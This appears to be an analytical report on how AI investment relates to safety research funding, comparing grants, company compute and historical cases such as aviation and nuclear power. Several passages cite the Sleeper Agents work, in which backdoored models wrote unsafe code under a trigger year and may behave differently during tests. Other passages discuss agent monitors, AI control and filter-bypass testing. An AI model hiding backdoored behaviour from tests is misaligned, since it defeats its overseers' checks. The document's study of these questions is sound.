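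The timing suggests that the incidents prompted OpenAI to take these steps in August. A lack of money can't explain the wait, because OpenAI had closed its $122 billion round four months before the break-ins. Constantin reports that internal tests on August 7 also contributed to the pause. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. The company had defined that level in advance and paid for tests that could detect it, so earlier risk research helped cause the pause.

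Money probably made the response easier to afford. A company close to bankruptcy might not have accepted a two-week delay or a 20 percent cost on much of its research. But large spending commitments can make a pause expensive. Anthropic's five largest compute deals together average $103 billion a year, so two weeks would cost about $4 billion whether or not the company used the chips. Anthropic says demand exceeds its supply of compute, so it could reduce the loss by letting customers use the chips, as Larsen and Dean propose.

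Anthropic's 6 percent measurement is a useful baseline because it covers a week in mid-July, before most of the companies' responses. If Anthropic repeated the measurement for a week in September or October, the result would show whether safety research gained compute after the incidents but before the November share sale.

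## AI safety research outside the large companies

Even if developers spend little on safety, the wealth they create can fund research elsewhere, and some of it may already do so. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave away $34.9 million in 2025, mostly for AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has promised much more. So far, though, outside funding has grown far more slowly than investment in developers.

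### Money and people

The table compares publicly recorded grants and government budgets for AI safety with the money OpenAI and Anthropic raised. OpenAI's total includes money that investors had promised but not yet paid.

| Period | Recorded outside funding | Raised by OpenAI and Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | $242 million | At least $11 billion | At least 45 to 1 |
| 2024 to June 2026 | $335 million | About $300 billion | About 900 to 1 |

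The second period is six months longer, so outside funding rose only from about $121 million to $134 million a year. Half a year of funding at the later rate is about a fifth of the $356 million that Anthropic might have spent on compute for safety research in the first half of 2026.

The records omit some grants, and they count some government programs in full in the year they were announced, although the money will take several years to spend. Still, the missing grants would have to be enormous to change the comparison.

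Charitable money for AI safety has also gone to developers. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave OpenAI $30 million, about 70 percent of the foundation's spending on technical AI safety that year.

A headcount from September 2025 found about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety, up from around 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and the rest mostly worked on policy or supported the field. The count included safety teams at the large companies, so fewer than 600 people did technical research outside them. If 800 people worked outside the companies and each cost $200,000 a year, including offices and computing, the total would be $160 million a year, close to the recorded funding.

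### What donors and governments promised in 2026

In March 2026, Bret Taylor, chair of the OpenAI Foundation, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) puts the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at around $130 billion and its total giving in 2024 at about $7.6 million. The 2024 total included two safety grants of about $1 million each.

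Most of the $1 billion is not for AI safety. By the middle of the year, the Foundation had announced $100 million for life sciences and, according to the newsletter Sources, $250 million for research on the economy. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* adds $50 million for community groups. That money went to 163 nonprofits in October, according to the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

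The program closest to safety research is AI resilience. Its head, Wojciech Zaremba, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. He gave no separate figure for model safety. An equal split among the four areas would give it about $33 million, or 3 percent of the $1 billion. That would still be large for the field, since Open Philanthropy spent between $28 million and $50 million on technical AI safety in 2024, depending on how one counts.

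The OpenAI Foundation later described itself as "well on our way" to the $1 billion, without saying how much it had paid. It was also hiring for more than 20 positions, including a head of grant operations. The foundation gave away $7.6 million in 2024, so it has to build its own absorptive capacity before it can choose good projects for a hundred times that amount.

OpenAI itself made a separate $1 billion pledge in September to provide AI tools, training and technical help to organizations that run essential services (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). The pledge may prevent attacks, but most of it pays for using existing defenses, not for research.

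Britain's new funding comes from taxpayers. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests powerful models before their release. If the Institute spends this over three years, its budget of roughly £50 million a year will grow by about 80 percent. The announcement came in October, after the summer's security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had increased pressure on governments. Those incidents are a more likely cause of the new funding than the developers' wealth. The same government budget added £140 million to a fund that invests in British AI companies, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

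The government also set up the AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in company commitments. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. The lab will first use AI to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines and treatments. This is security research against biological threats and will do little to explain why AI systems misbehave.

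A credit is worth less to the lab than cash because it cannot pay a biologist's salary. It may also cost the company much less than its face value. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute for customers. At that ratio, £100 million of credits would cost it about £15 million. But if Anthropic has to turn away paying customers to free the chips, it could lose nearly the full £100 million in revenue.

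Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has promised computing resources worth $50 million a year. At $2.50 per chip per hour, that would pay for about 2,300 chips running all year. These resources would help researchers who have ideas but lack chips, but a group that lacks staff could use little of them.

| Commitment | Cash | Computing, credits and access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | More than $130 million | None announced | Grants being finalized in mid-2026 |
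| UK AI Security Institute | £120 million | None announced | In the October budget |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Up to £200 million | Announced in October |
| Nvidia | None announced | $50 million a year | Promised |

Promises of this kind can fall through. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave AI safety projects between $19 million and $32 million in about six months. FTX went bankrupt that November. The Future Fund closed, and some recipients had to return their grants. A group that depends on a donor's shares in AI companies runs a similar risk, because the shares could lose value before the donor sells them.

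### Higher pay at developers

Goolsbee found that federal research budgets had raised scientists' wages, and the AI boom seems to have done the same on a larger scale. In 2025 the AI Security Institute advertised senior technical jobs at up to £145,000, or about $194,000. Anthropic advertised interpretability jobs in the United States starting at $315,000, not counting any shares. Some of the difference reflects higher American salaries in general, but the institute would still have to pay at least 60 percent more to match Anthropic's offer.

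AI researchers in general have moved to where the funding is. By 2020 about 70 percent of new American PhDs in AI took jobs in industry, up from about 21 percent in 2004. Developers and their foundations also recruit from the organizations that fund or oversee safety work. The OpenAI Foundation's head of life sciences came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes praise for the new British lab from Matt Clifford, an Anthropic executive who had earlier advised the prime minister on AI.

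Researchers also move from the companies to outside organizations. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and founded the group that became METR. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and started the AI Futures Project. Both had gained knowledge at the companies that was useful in their outside work.

The pay gap therefore makes hiring harder, but it doesn't measure how many researchers the outside field has lost. A researcher who moves to a developer may continue the same safety work with better tools. The public loses the most when the researcher had been checking the developer's claims, or when the developer keeps the new results secret.

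### Money and access from the companies under study

Critics may hesitate to embarrass a company that pays them. In medicine, where researchers have studied this problem for decades, studies paid for by a product's manufacturer reach favorable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. This is partly because manufacturers choose which questions to fund. The effect may be larger or smaller in AI, but the incentive is similar.

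Some of OpenAI's grants include protections for researchers' independence. In February 2026 it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the fund's total at more than £27 million, so OpenAI supplied about a fifth. The Institute chooses the projects, and OpenAI says its money does not influence the choice. In November OpenAI pledged $2 million for research on children's safety. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026), the researchers will control their conclusions and can publish negative results.

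OpenAI has a more direct role in a program for policy research. Semafor reports that 14 projects, selected from proposals OpenAI requested, will share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has interfered with their findings. But even a group with the right to publish may worry that a damaging result will hurt its chances of another grant.

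METR avoids part of this problem by refusing payment from companies for its evaluations. It still needs their permission to study unreleased models and internal records, and Anthropic's redactions show that a company can also limit what METR publishes.

The Biosecurity Lab will have similar limits. It will get OpenAI's best relevant models through the company's Rosalind Biodefense program, and Google DeepMind "will look to provide" access to its models. The British government has not announced a legal right to use either company's models.

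Companies can also withdraw access from researchers they dislike. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced scenes from copyrighted films, and Midjourney repeatedly banned his accounts. In 2024 more than 350 researchers and others signed a letter asking AI companies to stop suspending or suing people who test their products in good faith.

Companies can have good reasons to restrict access. A model that finds unknown flaws in web browsers would help criminals as well as researchers. But a government institute could check applicants' backgrounds and decide who needs access, so the company would not have to choose its own examiners.

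Researchers don't need permission to study models that anyone can download. These models work for many experiments, but they cannot show how a developer's newest private system behaves. Findings from weaker models may also be too reassuring, as the *Sleeper Agents* results suggest.

### When outside work replaces company work

Some people in the field argue that donors should also consider how companies will respond to their grants. Suppose a company expects to gain from spending $50 million to prevent customers from misusing its model. A donor then pays for $10 million of the same work and publishes it. The company can use the results and spend only $40 million, so total spending on the work remains $50 million. If the company moves the savings to capability research, the donation may even speed up the technology's development.

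The argument became more important after the break-ins of July 2026, because they gave companies stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security. Outsiders are now more likely to fund work that a company would have done itself a few months later. Anthropic's automated attacker is an example, because a company that sells a model has an obvious reason to find ways around the model's filters before criminals do.

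A more controversial version of the argument is that outside research may delay government action if it prevents small accidents without solving the deeper problem. Small accidents serve as warnings that make companies, voters and governments take the danger more seriously. On this view, donors should favor work that companies have little reason to do, such as ambitious alignment research, political advocacy or ways to check whether countries are obeying a treaty on AI.

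There are several replies. Companies may respond slowly, and even by this argument, OpenAI was spending too little on safety before July. Research that arrives six months earlier can matter when a model will be in wide use within a year. Published work also reaches every developer, including those that would never have paid for it.

Outside work can also increase what companies spend, because a company has to fix any dangerous flaw that an independent test reveals. The company cannot replace such a test with its own, since the purpose is to check the company's claims. OpenAI gave a related reason for funding the Alignment Project, saying that outside teams can pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap."

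The case for leaving warning signs in place is weaker. A small accident might lead to a good law, but it might also harm people, or be larger than expected. Its proponents agree that strict controls become essential once AI systems could take over from humans, but they do not know when that will be. AI companies may also respond to political advocacy with more lobbying.

Whether a grant is worthwhile depends largely on how much of the work companies would have done anyway. If they would have done 70 percent of a $10 million project at about the same time, the donor has added $3 million of research. Nobody has good estimates of this percentage for AI safety, but it is probably high for blocking misuse of a commercial product and low for independent testing.

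### New companies with a safety mission

Investors have also put large sums into new companies that promise to make safety their main purpose. Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. The company raised $1 billion that September and a reported $2 billion the following spring, at a valuation of about $32 billion. The combined $3 billion is roughly nine times all recorded outside funding from 2024 to June 2026.

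The company said its only product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. Without other products to sell, it expected to avoid the commercial pressure that Leike had complained about at OpenAI. But it also planned to improve capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so it is an AI developer, and its capital is not reserved for safety research.

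By the end of 2025, Safe Superintelligence had published no technical research. It may have made important discoveries, and secrecy could keep dangerous ones from its rivals. But outsiders could not use or check its safety work, or see how it divided its money. The superalignment team, by comparison, published its best-known paper within six months of starting. In November 2025, Sutskever said he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually so people could see what it does.

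Smaller organizations have shared more. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, had already released tools that let anyone examine two of Meta's downloadable models before it raised $50 million in 2025. That same year, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio started LawZero, a nonprofit with about $30 million in funding, to develop AI that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. He and his colleagues had published their plan before LawZero opened.

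Anthropic also started with a safety mission and has published much safety research, but it has become one of the fastest developers of powerful AI. Donors and investors who want to support safety research therefore have reason to ask what a new laboratory will build as well as what it will study.

### Does money lead or follow research?

If funding starts new lines of research, grants should usually come before a rise in papers, whereas they should follow it if donors wait until a subject is popular. The table sorts the recorded grants by subject and compares them with the history of research on each. AI control is the study of how to safely use AI systems that may be working against their operators.

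| Subject | Recorded grants | Research | Which seems to come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $1 million in total | 34 papers in 2020, 657 in 2025 | Research |
| Evaluations of dangerous abilities | None before 2024, then $97 million | Specialist groups from 2022 | Research |
| AI control | $9.4 million in 2021 alone | A formal research program by 2023 | Money |
| Governance | $0.4 million in 2018, $18.4 million in 2023 | Papers grew more slowly | Money |

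Two of these results are unreliable because of gaps in the records. The interpretability figure leaves out what Anthropic and other companies spent on their own teams, Goodfire's $50 million from investors, and general grants to organizations that did interpretability among other things. The records contain no grants for evaluations before 2024, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the group that became METR in 2023. About $66 million of the later $97 million is the budgets of public bodies in Canada, Australia and the European Union, and the Canadian and Australian budgets cover several years.

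The result for AI control has a different problem, which is that the early money went to Redwood Research, a nonprofit, when it was still working on interpretability and on making models more reliable. Open Philanthropy had usefully funded researchers who later developed AI control, but it had not funded AI control itself before the papers appeared. So the table supports no general rule about whether funding comes before or after research.

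The total number of papers is a clearer measure, although it depends on which words researchers use. A search that counts each paper once found 351 on AI safety in 2021, 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. Recorded outside funding grew by only about a tenth between the two periods in the first table, so it cannot explain most of this increase. Many of the papers came from companies, or from universities with other funding.

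The rapid growth began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT drew many people into AI safety research, and researchers could test strong models from OpenAI and its competitors at little cost. Investors had paid to develop those models, and may have helped outside research more by doing so than donors did through grants.

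## When the historical cases apply to AI

ChatGPT let a university student test a strong AI model for a few dollars. Nobody could have tested a commercial reactor or a hydrogen bomb that way, so the history of those technologies may understate how much investors' money helps AI safety research. Other differences could make that history overstate the help. The table compares the cases on seven conditions that could change the effect of funding. Many entries are judgments, especially the dates when use became widespread. The AI dates run from Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI in 2019 to the release of ChatGPT.

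| Case | Who paid | Money set aside for safety or security? | Who bore the cost of accidents | Failures visible and survivable? | Could an independent body demand changes? | From large funding to wide use | Did the safety work add risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Government, then companies | No | Owners up to a cap, then the public | Visible but rare; survivable for the industry | From 1975 | About 15 years | Little |
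| Nuclear weapons | Government | Sometimes, as for locks | Crews and the public | Often secret; survivable so far | No | About 10 years | Slightly more duds |
| Aviation | Companies, governments, donors | Some grants | Passengers and companies | Visible; survivable for the industry | Yes | Decades | Little, mostly to test pilots |
| Biodefense | Government | Yes | Laboratory staff and the public | Partly hidden; survivable so far | In part | Nearly 20 years for the new smallpox vaccine | Yes |
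| Genome project | Government | Yes, up to 5% | People whose data others misused | Hard to see; survivable | No | About 20 years | None known |
| Nanotechnology | Government and companies | No, only a reported share | Workers and consumers | Slow to appear; survivable | In part | About 5 years | Little |
| Self-driving cars | Mostly investors | No | Road users, then companies | Visible; survivable for the industry | Yes, through permits | About 11 years | Some, on public roads |
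| AI | Investors, then customers | No, only pledges | Users and outsiders | Partly visible; survivable so far | Very little | About 3 years, then months per model | Sometimes |

No other row matches AI's throughout, so each condition needs its own comparison.

### Learning from small failures

Aviation is the best example of engineers learning from failure. Downer, who studies technology at the University of Bristol, argues in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that tests alone could not have made jetliners so reliable. Their critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours, and no test can reproduce everything that might happen in that time. Boeing put half a section of 737 fuselage through 150,000 pressure cycles without a major crack. But in 1988 a 737 tore open over Hawaii because it was old, poorly bonded and corroded by salt water. Manufacturers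 closed such gaps between tests and real flight over decades by investigating failures and keeping their designs similar enough for the lessons to apply.

Suppose a fault causes a failure once in 10 million flight hours. A 5,000-hour test program has a 1-in-2,000 chance of revealing it. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year will have the failure about once every three years.

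AI developers have even more experience to learn from. Anthropic's monitor checked over a billion agent decisions in August 2026, so a fault that appeared once in 10 million decisions would have occurred about 100 times that month, although the monitor might not have recognized it. But developers replace their models within months, and a lesson about one model may not hold for the next. Inspecting metal also doesn't change how it cracks, but an AI model may behave differently during tests, which could hide some faults. The models in *Sleeper Agents* wrote safe code when told it was one year and unsafe code when told it was another.

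AI also lacks some of aviation's institutions. Aviation keeps operators, regulators and accident investigators separate. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them. Investigators also have to look beyond broken parts. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that accidents can happen when every component works as specified, and that AI developers often confuse safety with better performance. For example, Cruise's engineers would not have learned that pulling over after a crash can be dangerous just by making their driving software more accurate.

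Learning well from small failures may not prevent the largest ones. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) analyzed 174 nuclear accidents. The accident rate per reactor fell from the 1970s on. Among accidents that cost at least $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterward. But the worst accidents became much worse, and Fukushima caused nearly 60 percent of all the damage since 1946.

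In the model for the period after 1980, the share of accidents above a given cost is inversely proportional to that cost raised to the power of 0.55. About 28 percent of accidents above $20 million therefore exceed $200 million, and 8 percent exceed $2 billion. Fuller reporting of small accidents after Three Mile Island may explain part of the lower median, and the estimate for the largest accidents rests on very few cases. Still, fewer minor AI incidents would be weak evidence that a major one had become less likely.

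### Building dangerous systems to study them

Some AI safety research needs strong models, just as some biodefense research needs live anthrax. In both fields, a single theft could do great harm, because a thief could grow more bacteria from a small sample or copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The comparison fails in one respect, which is that strong models are also products. Their developers have a commercial reason to make them stronger, and anthrax researchers had no such reason to make more potent strains.

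Small test rigs in reactor engineering and small models in AI can both give useful warnings, but researchers may not know in advance whether the results will be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Emergency cooling worked better in LOFT than tests on the small Idaho rig had suggested. In *Sleeper Agents*, the hidden behavior was harder to remove from large models than tests on small ones would have suggested.

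A developer that builds a strong model to study it also needs time to do so before rivals catch up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Toby Ord considers how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. He concludes that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they have a powerful system, because even with wartime secrecy the main ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for research.

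Safety research can also increase risk by making developers more confident. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety encourages firms to deploy less mature systems sooner. For example, if a monitor halves the risk from each AI agent and the company then runs three times as many agents, the total risk rises by half.

### Buying research labor as compute

None of the older cases closely matches a developer that can rent thousands of automated researchers. NIAID could not train microbiologists as fast as its budget grew, so much of the money went to contracts and buildings. Self-driving companies are a closer match because they could simulate more miles as soon as their computing budgets grew, though people still had to decide which dangers to simulate.

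The same limit may apply to AI. Suppose running experiments takes half the time in a safety project, and choosing questions and judging results takes the other half. If AI agents ran all the experiments instantly, the project would still take half as long as before. If people were needed for only a tenth of the work, it would go ten times as fast. Biodefense is therefore a poor guide to work that a computer can score, but a better one to work that still depends on a few experienced people.

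Cheap AI research labor also differs from an ordinary budget increase because a company can move its agents from safety to capability research in a day. A microbiologist trained to study plague could not switch to reactor design that quickly. A surge of safety work by AI agents therefore gives less assurance that the work will continue the following year.

### Private rather than public money

Studies of the nuclear analogy often mention that private industry dominates AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. This difference is a strong objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons but a weaker one to comparing it with nuclear power, since the private companies General Electric and Westinghouse started the reactor boom by selling plants at a loss.

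Self-driving cars are a closer match to AI, since investors funded several competing companies. But a robotaxi company needs a permit where it operates, and officials can withdraw it, as California did with Cruise. American AI developers need no such permit to release a model, and customers almost anywhere can start using it the same day. A company can still choose a slow rollout, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

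The genome project's set-aside is harder to copy with private money. Congress could protect 5 percent of the NIH's genome budget because it controlled the whole budget. Among the historical cases, the nearest equivalent for private developers is the testing that aircraft certification requires. A company whose designs are hard to test has to pay for more testing, though certification does not fix the share of spending that goes to it. For AI, required testing would work only to the extent that regulators knew which tests to require.

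### Harms without a second chance

Investigators found the Comet's weakness after two crashes, and later aircraft were safer because of it. Society can learn this way only if it can recover from the first serious accident. Suppose each new version of a technology has a 5 percent chance of a serious accident, but engineers learn enough from the first accident to cut the chance to 1 percent for later versions. Over 40 versions, there will be about 1.1 accidents on average. If society cannot recover from an accident, it has only a 13 percent chance of getting through all 40 versions safely.

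Nuclear weapons are the closest match to AI, because an accidental explosion might have killed very many people or started a war. Weapons engineers could burn and crush parts to estimate how often they failed, then combine two switches that failed independently. AI developers cannot easily do the same. If one copy of a model checks another, both may miss the same problems. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2024) says that scenarios of AI catastrophe are less detailed and rigorous than those for nuclear war. That makes it harder to know what to test, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

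Estimates of rare disasters can be badly wrong. *Book Review*, an essay on Wellock's *Safe Enough?*, reports that in late 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission estimated the chance of major core damage at one in 100 million per reactor-year. Four years later, WASH-1400 put the chance 5,000 times as high.

Later accidents suggest that even the less optimistic estimates of reactor risk were too low. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three core-damage accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, treating Fukushima as one, where a common estimate implied about one. This could be bad luck, since the chance of three or more accidents at the estimated rate is 8 to 19 percent. Bad luck is a much less likely explanation for the two large releases of radioactive material, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. The estimates implied about 0.1 releases, which makes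 the chance of two or more only about 0.5 percent. The estimates weren't based on Chernobyl's type of reactor, so the comparison isn't exact.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that, despite such stakes, AI developers often follow the "move fast and break things" habits of consumer software, where a failure is usually only an inconvenience.

### Opposite predictions from aviation and nuclear power

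Suppose investors give an AI developer ten times as much money, and it uses the money to serve more customers. The history of aviation suggests that the system will become safer, because wider use reveals faults sooner, engineers fix them, and customers stay with the developer that has the better record. The history of nuclear power suggests the opposite, because the developer will sell newer and larger designs before it has learned enough from the old ones.

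*Book Review* compares aviation and nuclear power at the same age. Twenty-five years after the Wright brothers' first flight, a leading American airliner was a biplane that carried up to four passengers. Twenty-five years after the first nuclear chain reaction, the United States had about eight commercial nuclear plants operating and 23 more under construction.

A single example can produce both predictions. In this example, each new AI design has one serious flaw, which causes a failure once in 10 million tasks. Engineers need to see five failures to identify the flaw, then need three months to fix it. The new money raises use from 10 million to 100 million tasks a month. In the second column of figures, the developer still keeps each design for a year. In the third, it also uses the money to replace its design every three months.

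| | Before the money | After, one design a year | After, four designs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months until five failures | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Months until the fix | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5, too late |
| Failures per design | 8 | 35 | 30 |
| Tasks per design | 120 million | 1,200 million | 300 million |
| Tasks per failure | 15 million | 34 million | 10 million |

If one new design comes out each year, the funding more than doubles the number of tasks per failure, as aviation suggests. If four come out, the failure rate ends up 50% higher than before the funding, because customers move to a new flawed design two weeks before engineers can fix the old one.

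Which prediction is right for AI depends mainly on whether a design stays in use longer than it takes to find and fix its flaws. Automated research could shorten that time. If agents cut the repair time from three months to one, the developer with four designs a year would have one failure per 20 million tasks, a lower rate than before the funding. It also matters whether lessons from one design apply to others. If every design had the same flaw, the fix would arrive two weeks into the second design and protect all later ones.

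Both conditions look favorable for common and visible failures, such as the filter bypasses that Anthropic's automated attacker finds, so aviation is a reasonable guide to them. Nuclear power is the better guide to rare or hidden faults in the newest models, because researchers may not see five failures and each model may soon be replaced by a stronger one with different faults.

Whether the historical cases apply also depends on whether people can recover from every failure. Suppose one failure in 1,000 does permanent damage to society. Without the funding, the chance of such damage during the life of one design is about 0.8 percent. With the funding and one design a year, the chance rises to about 3.4 percent, even though each task is safer. So even if the aviation prediction is right about the failure rate, it can be a poor reason for confidence.

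### A few famous cases

Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing similar governance for AI. That is sensible for testing popular arguments, but these cases may not represent new technologies in general. Suppose safety research kept up in 80 of 100 technology booms and fell behind in 20. If accidents made half of those 20 famous, and only one in 20 of the other booms became famous, historians would know of 10 cases where safety research fell behind and 4 where it kept up. They might wrongly conclude that it usually falls behind.

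Researchers can act on safety without a surge of capital or a disaster, as they did in genetic engineering. In the mid-1970s, scientists worried that altered microorganisms might cause cancer in people. They voluntarily stopped certain experiments until about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials could discuss the risks at a conference in Asilomar, California. Vermeer reports that laboratories everywhere observed the pause. But the pause depended on broad agreement about the risks in a fairly small field, and AI researchers do not have such agreement.

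Another limitation is that nearly all the cases here are American. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) similarly acknowledges that its historical cases focus on Europe and North America. It also warns that short histories can oversimplify causes, and that nanotechnology may be an imperfect stand-in for generative AI.

Even a fairer selection of cases would not show which conditions caused the outcomes. The seven conditions in the first table allow 128 combinations if each has only two values, but there are only seven older cases. Several conditions also changed together. After the anthrax letters, for example, biodefense researchers got more money and stricter security rules within about two years. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares six cases of AI governance and has the same difficulty, because institutional quality varies along with the capability gap between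 an AI system and its overseers. It presents its results as patterns, not statistical findings.

Above all, no case shows what would have happened with less money. If utilities had ordered fewer reactors in 1966, LOFT might have finished before large plants opened, or Congress might have lost interest in nuclear power and canceled LOFT. Hatz notes that other researchers accept limits of this kind. Ord writes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe point to the problem of learning from a single case with a possibly biased record. Comparisons within a case, such as *Klebsiella* with anthrax or Waymo with Uber, help a little, but these pairs differed in more than funding.

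The choice of analogy can also influence policy. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* describes how analogies affect which risks people study and which ones regulators take up. Someone who compares AI with the internet tends to favor openness, while someone who compares it with nuclear weapons looks for materials to control. People can choose the comparison that suits the policy they already prefer, so it helps to ask what a different case would have led them to predict.

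Historical comparisons can be useful even when the technologies differ. Hatz argues that a nuclear policy that would fail for AI can still provide a useful warning, and RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* treats history as a source of lessons, not blueprints. Comparisons with aviation need particular care because Downer's *Rational Accidents* finds that the practices behind aviation's safety record transfer poorly to other technologies.

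Claims about what always or never happens are the easiest to test with so few cases, because one counterexample is enough to disprove them. Light-water safety research was cut during the reactor boom, so safety research does not always grow with an industry's funding. The Guggenheim Fund's work on blind flight shows that money can speed it up. Both conclusions hold even if the cases are atypical, but they can't be used to estimate how often to expect the same results from AI.
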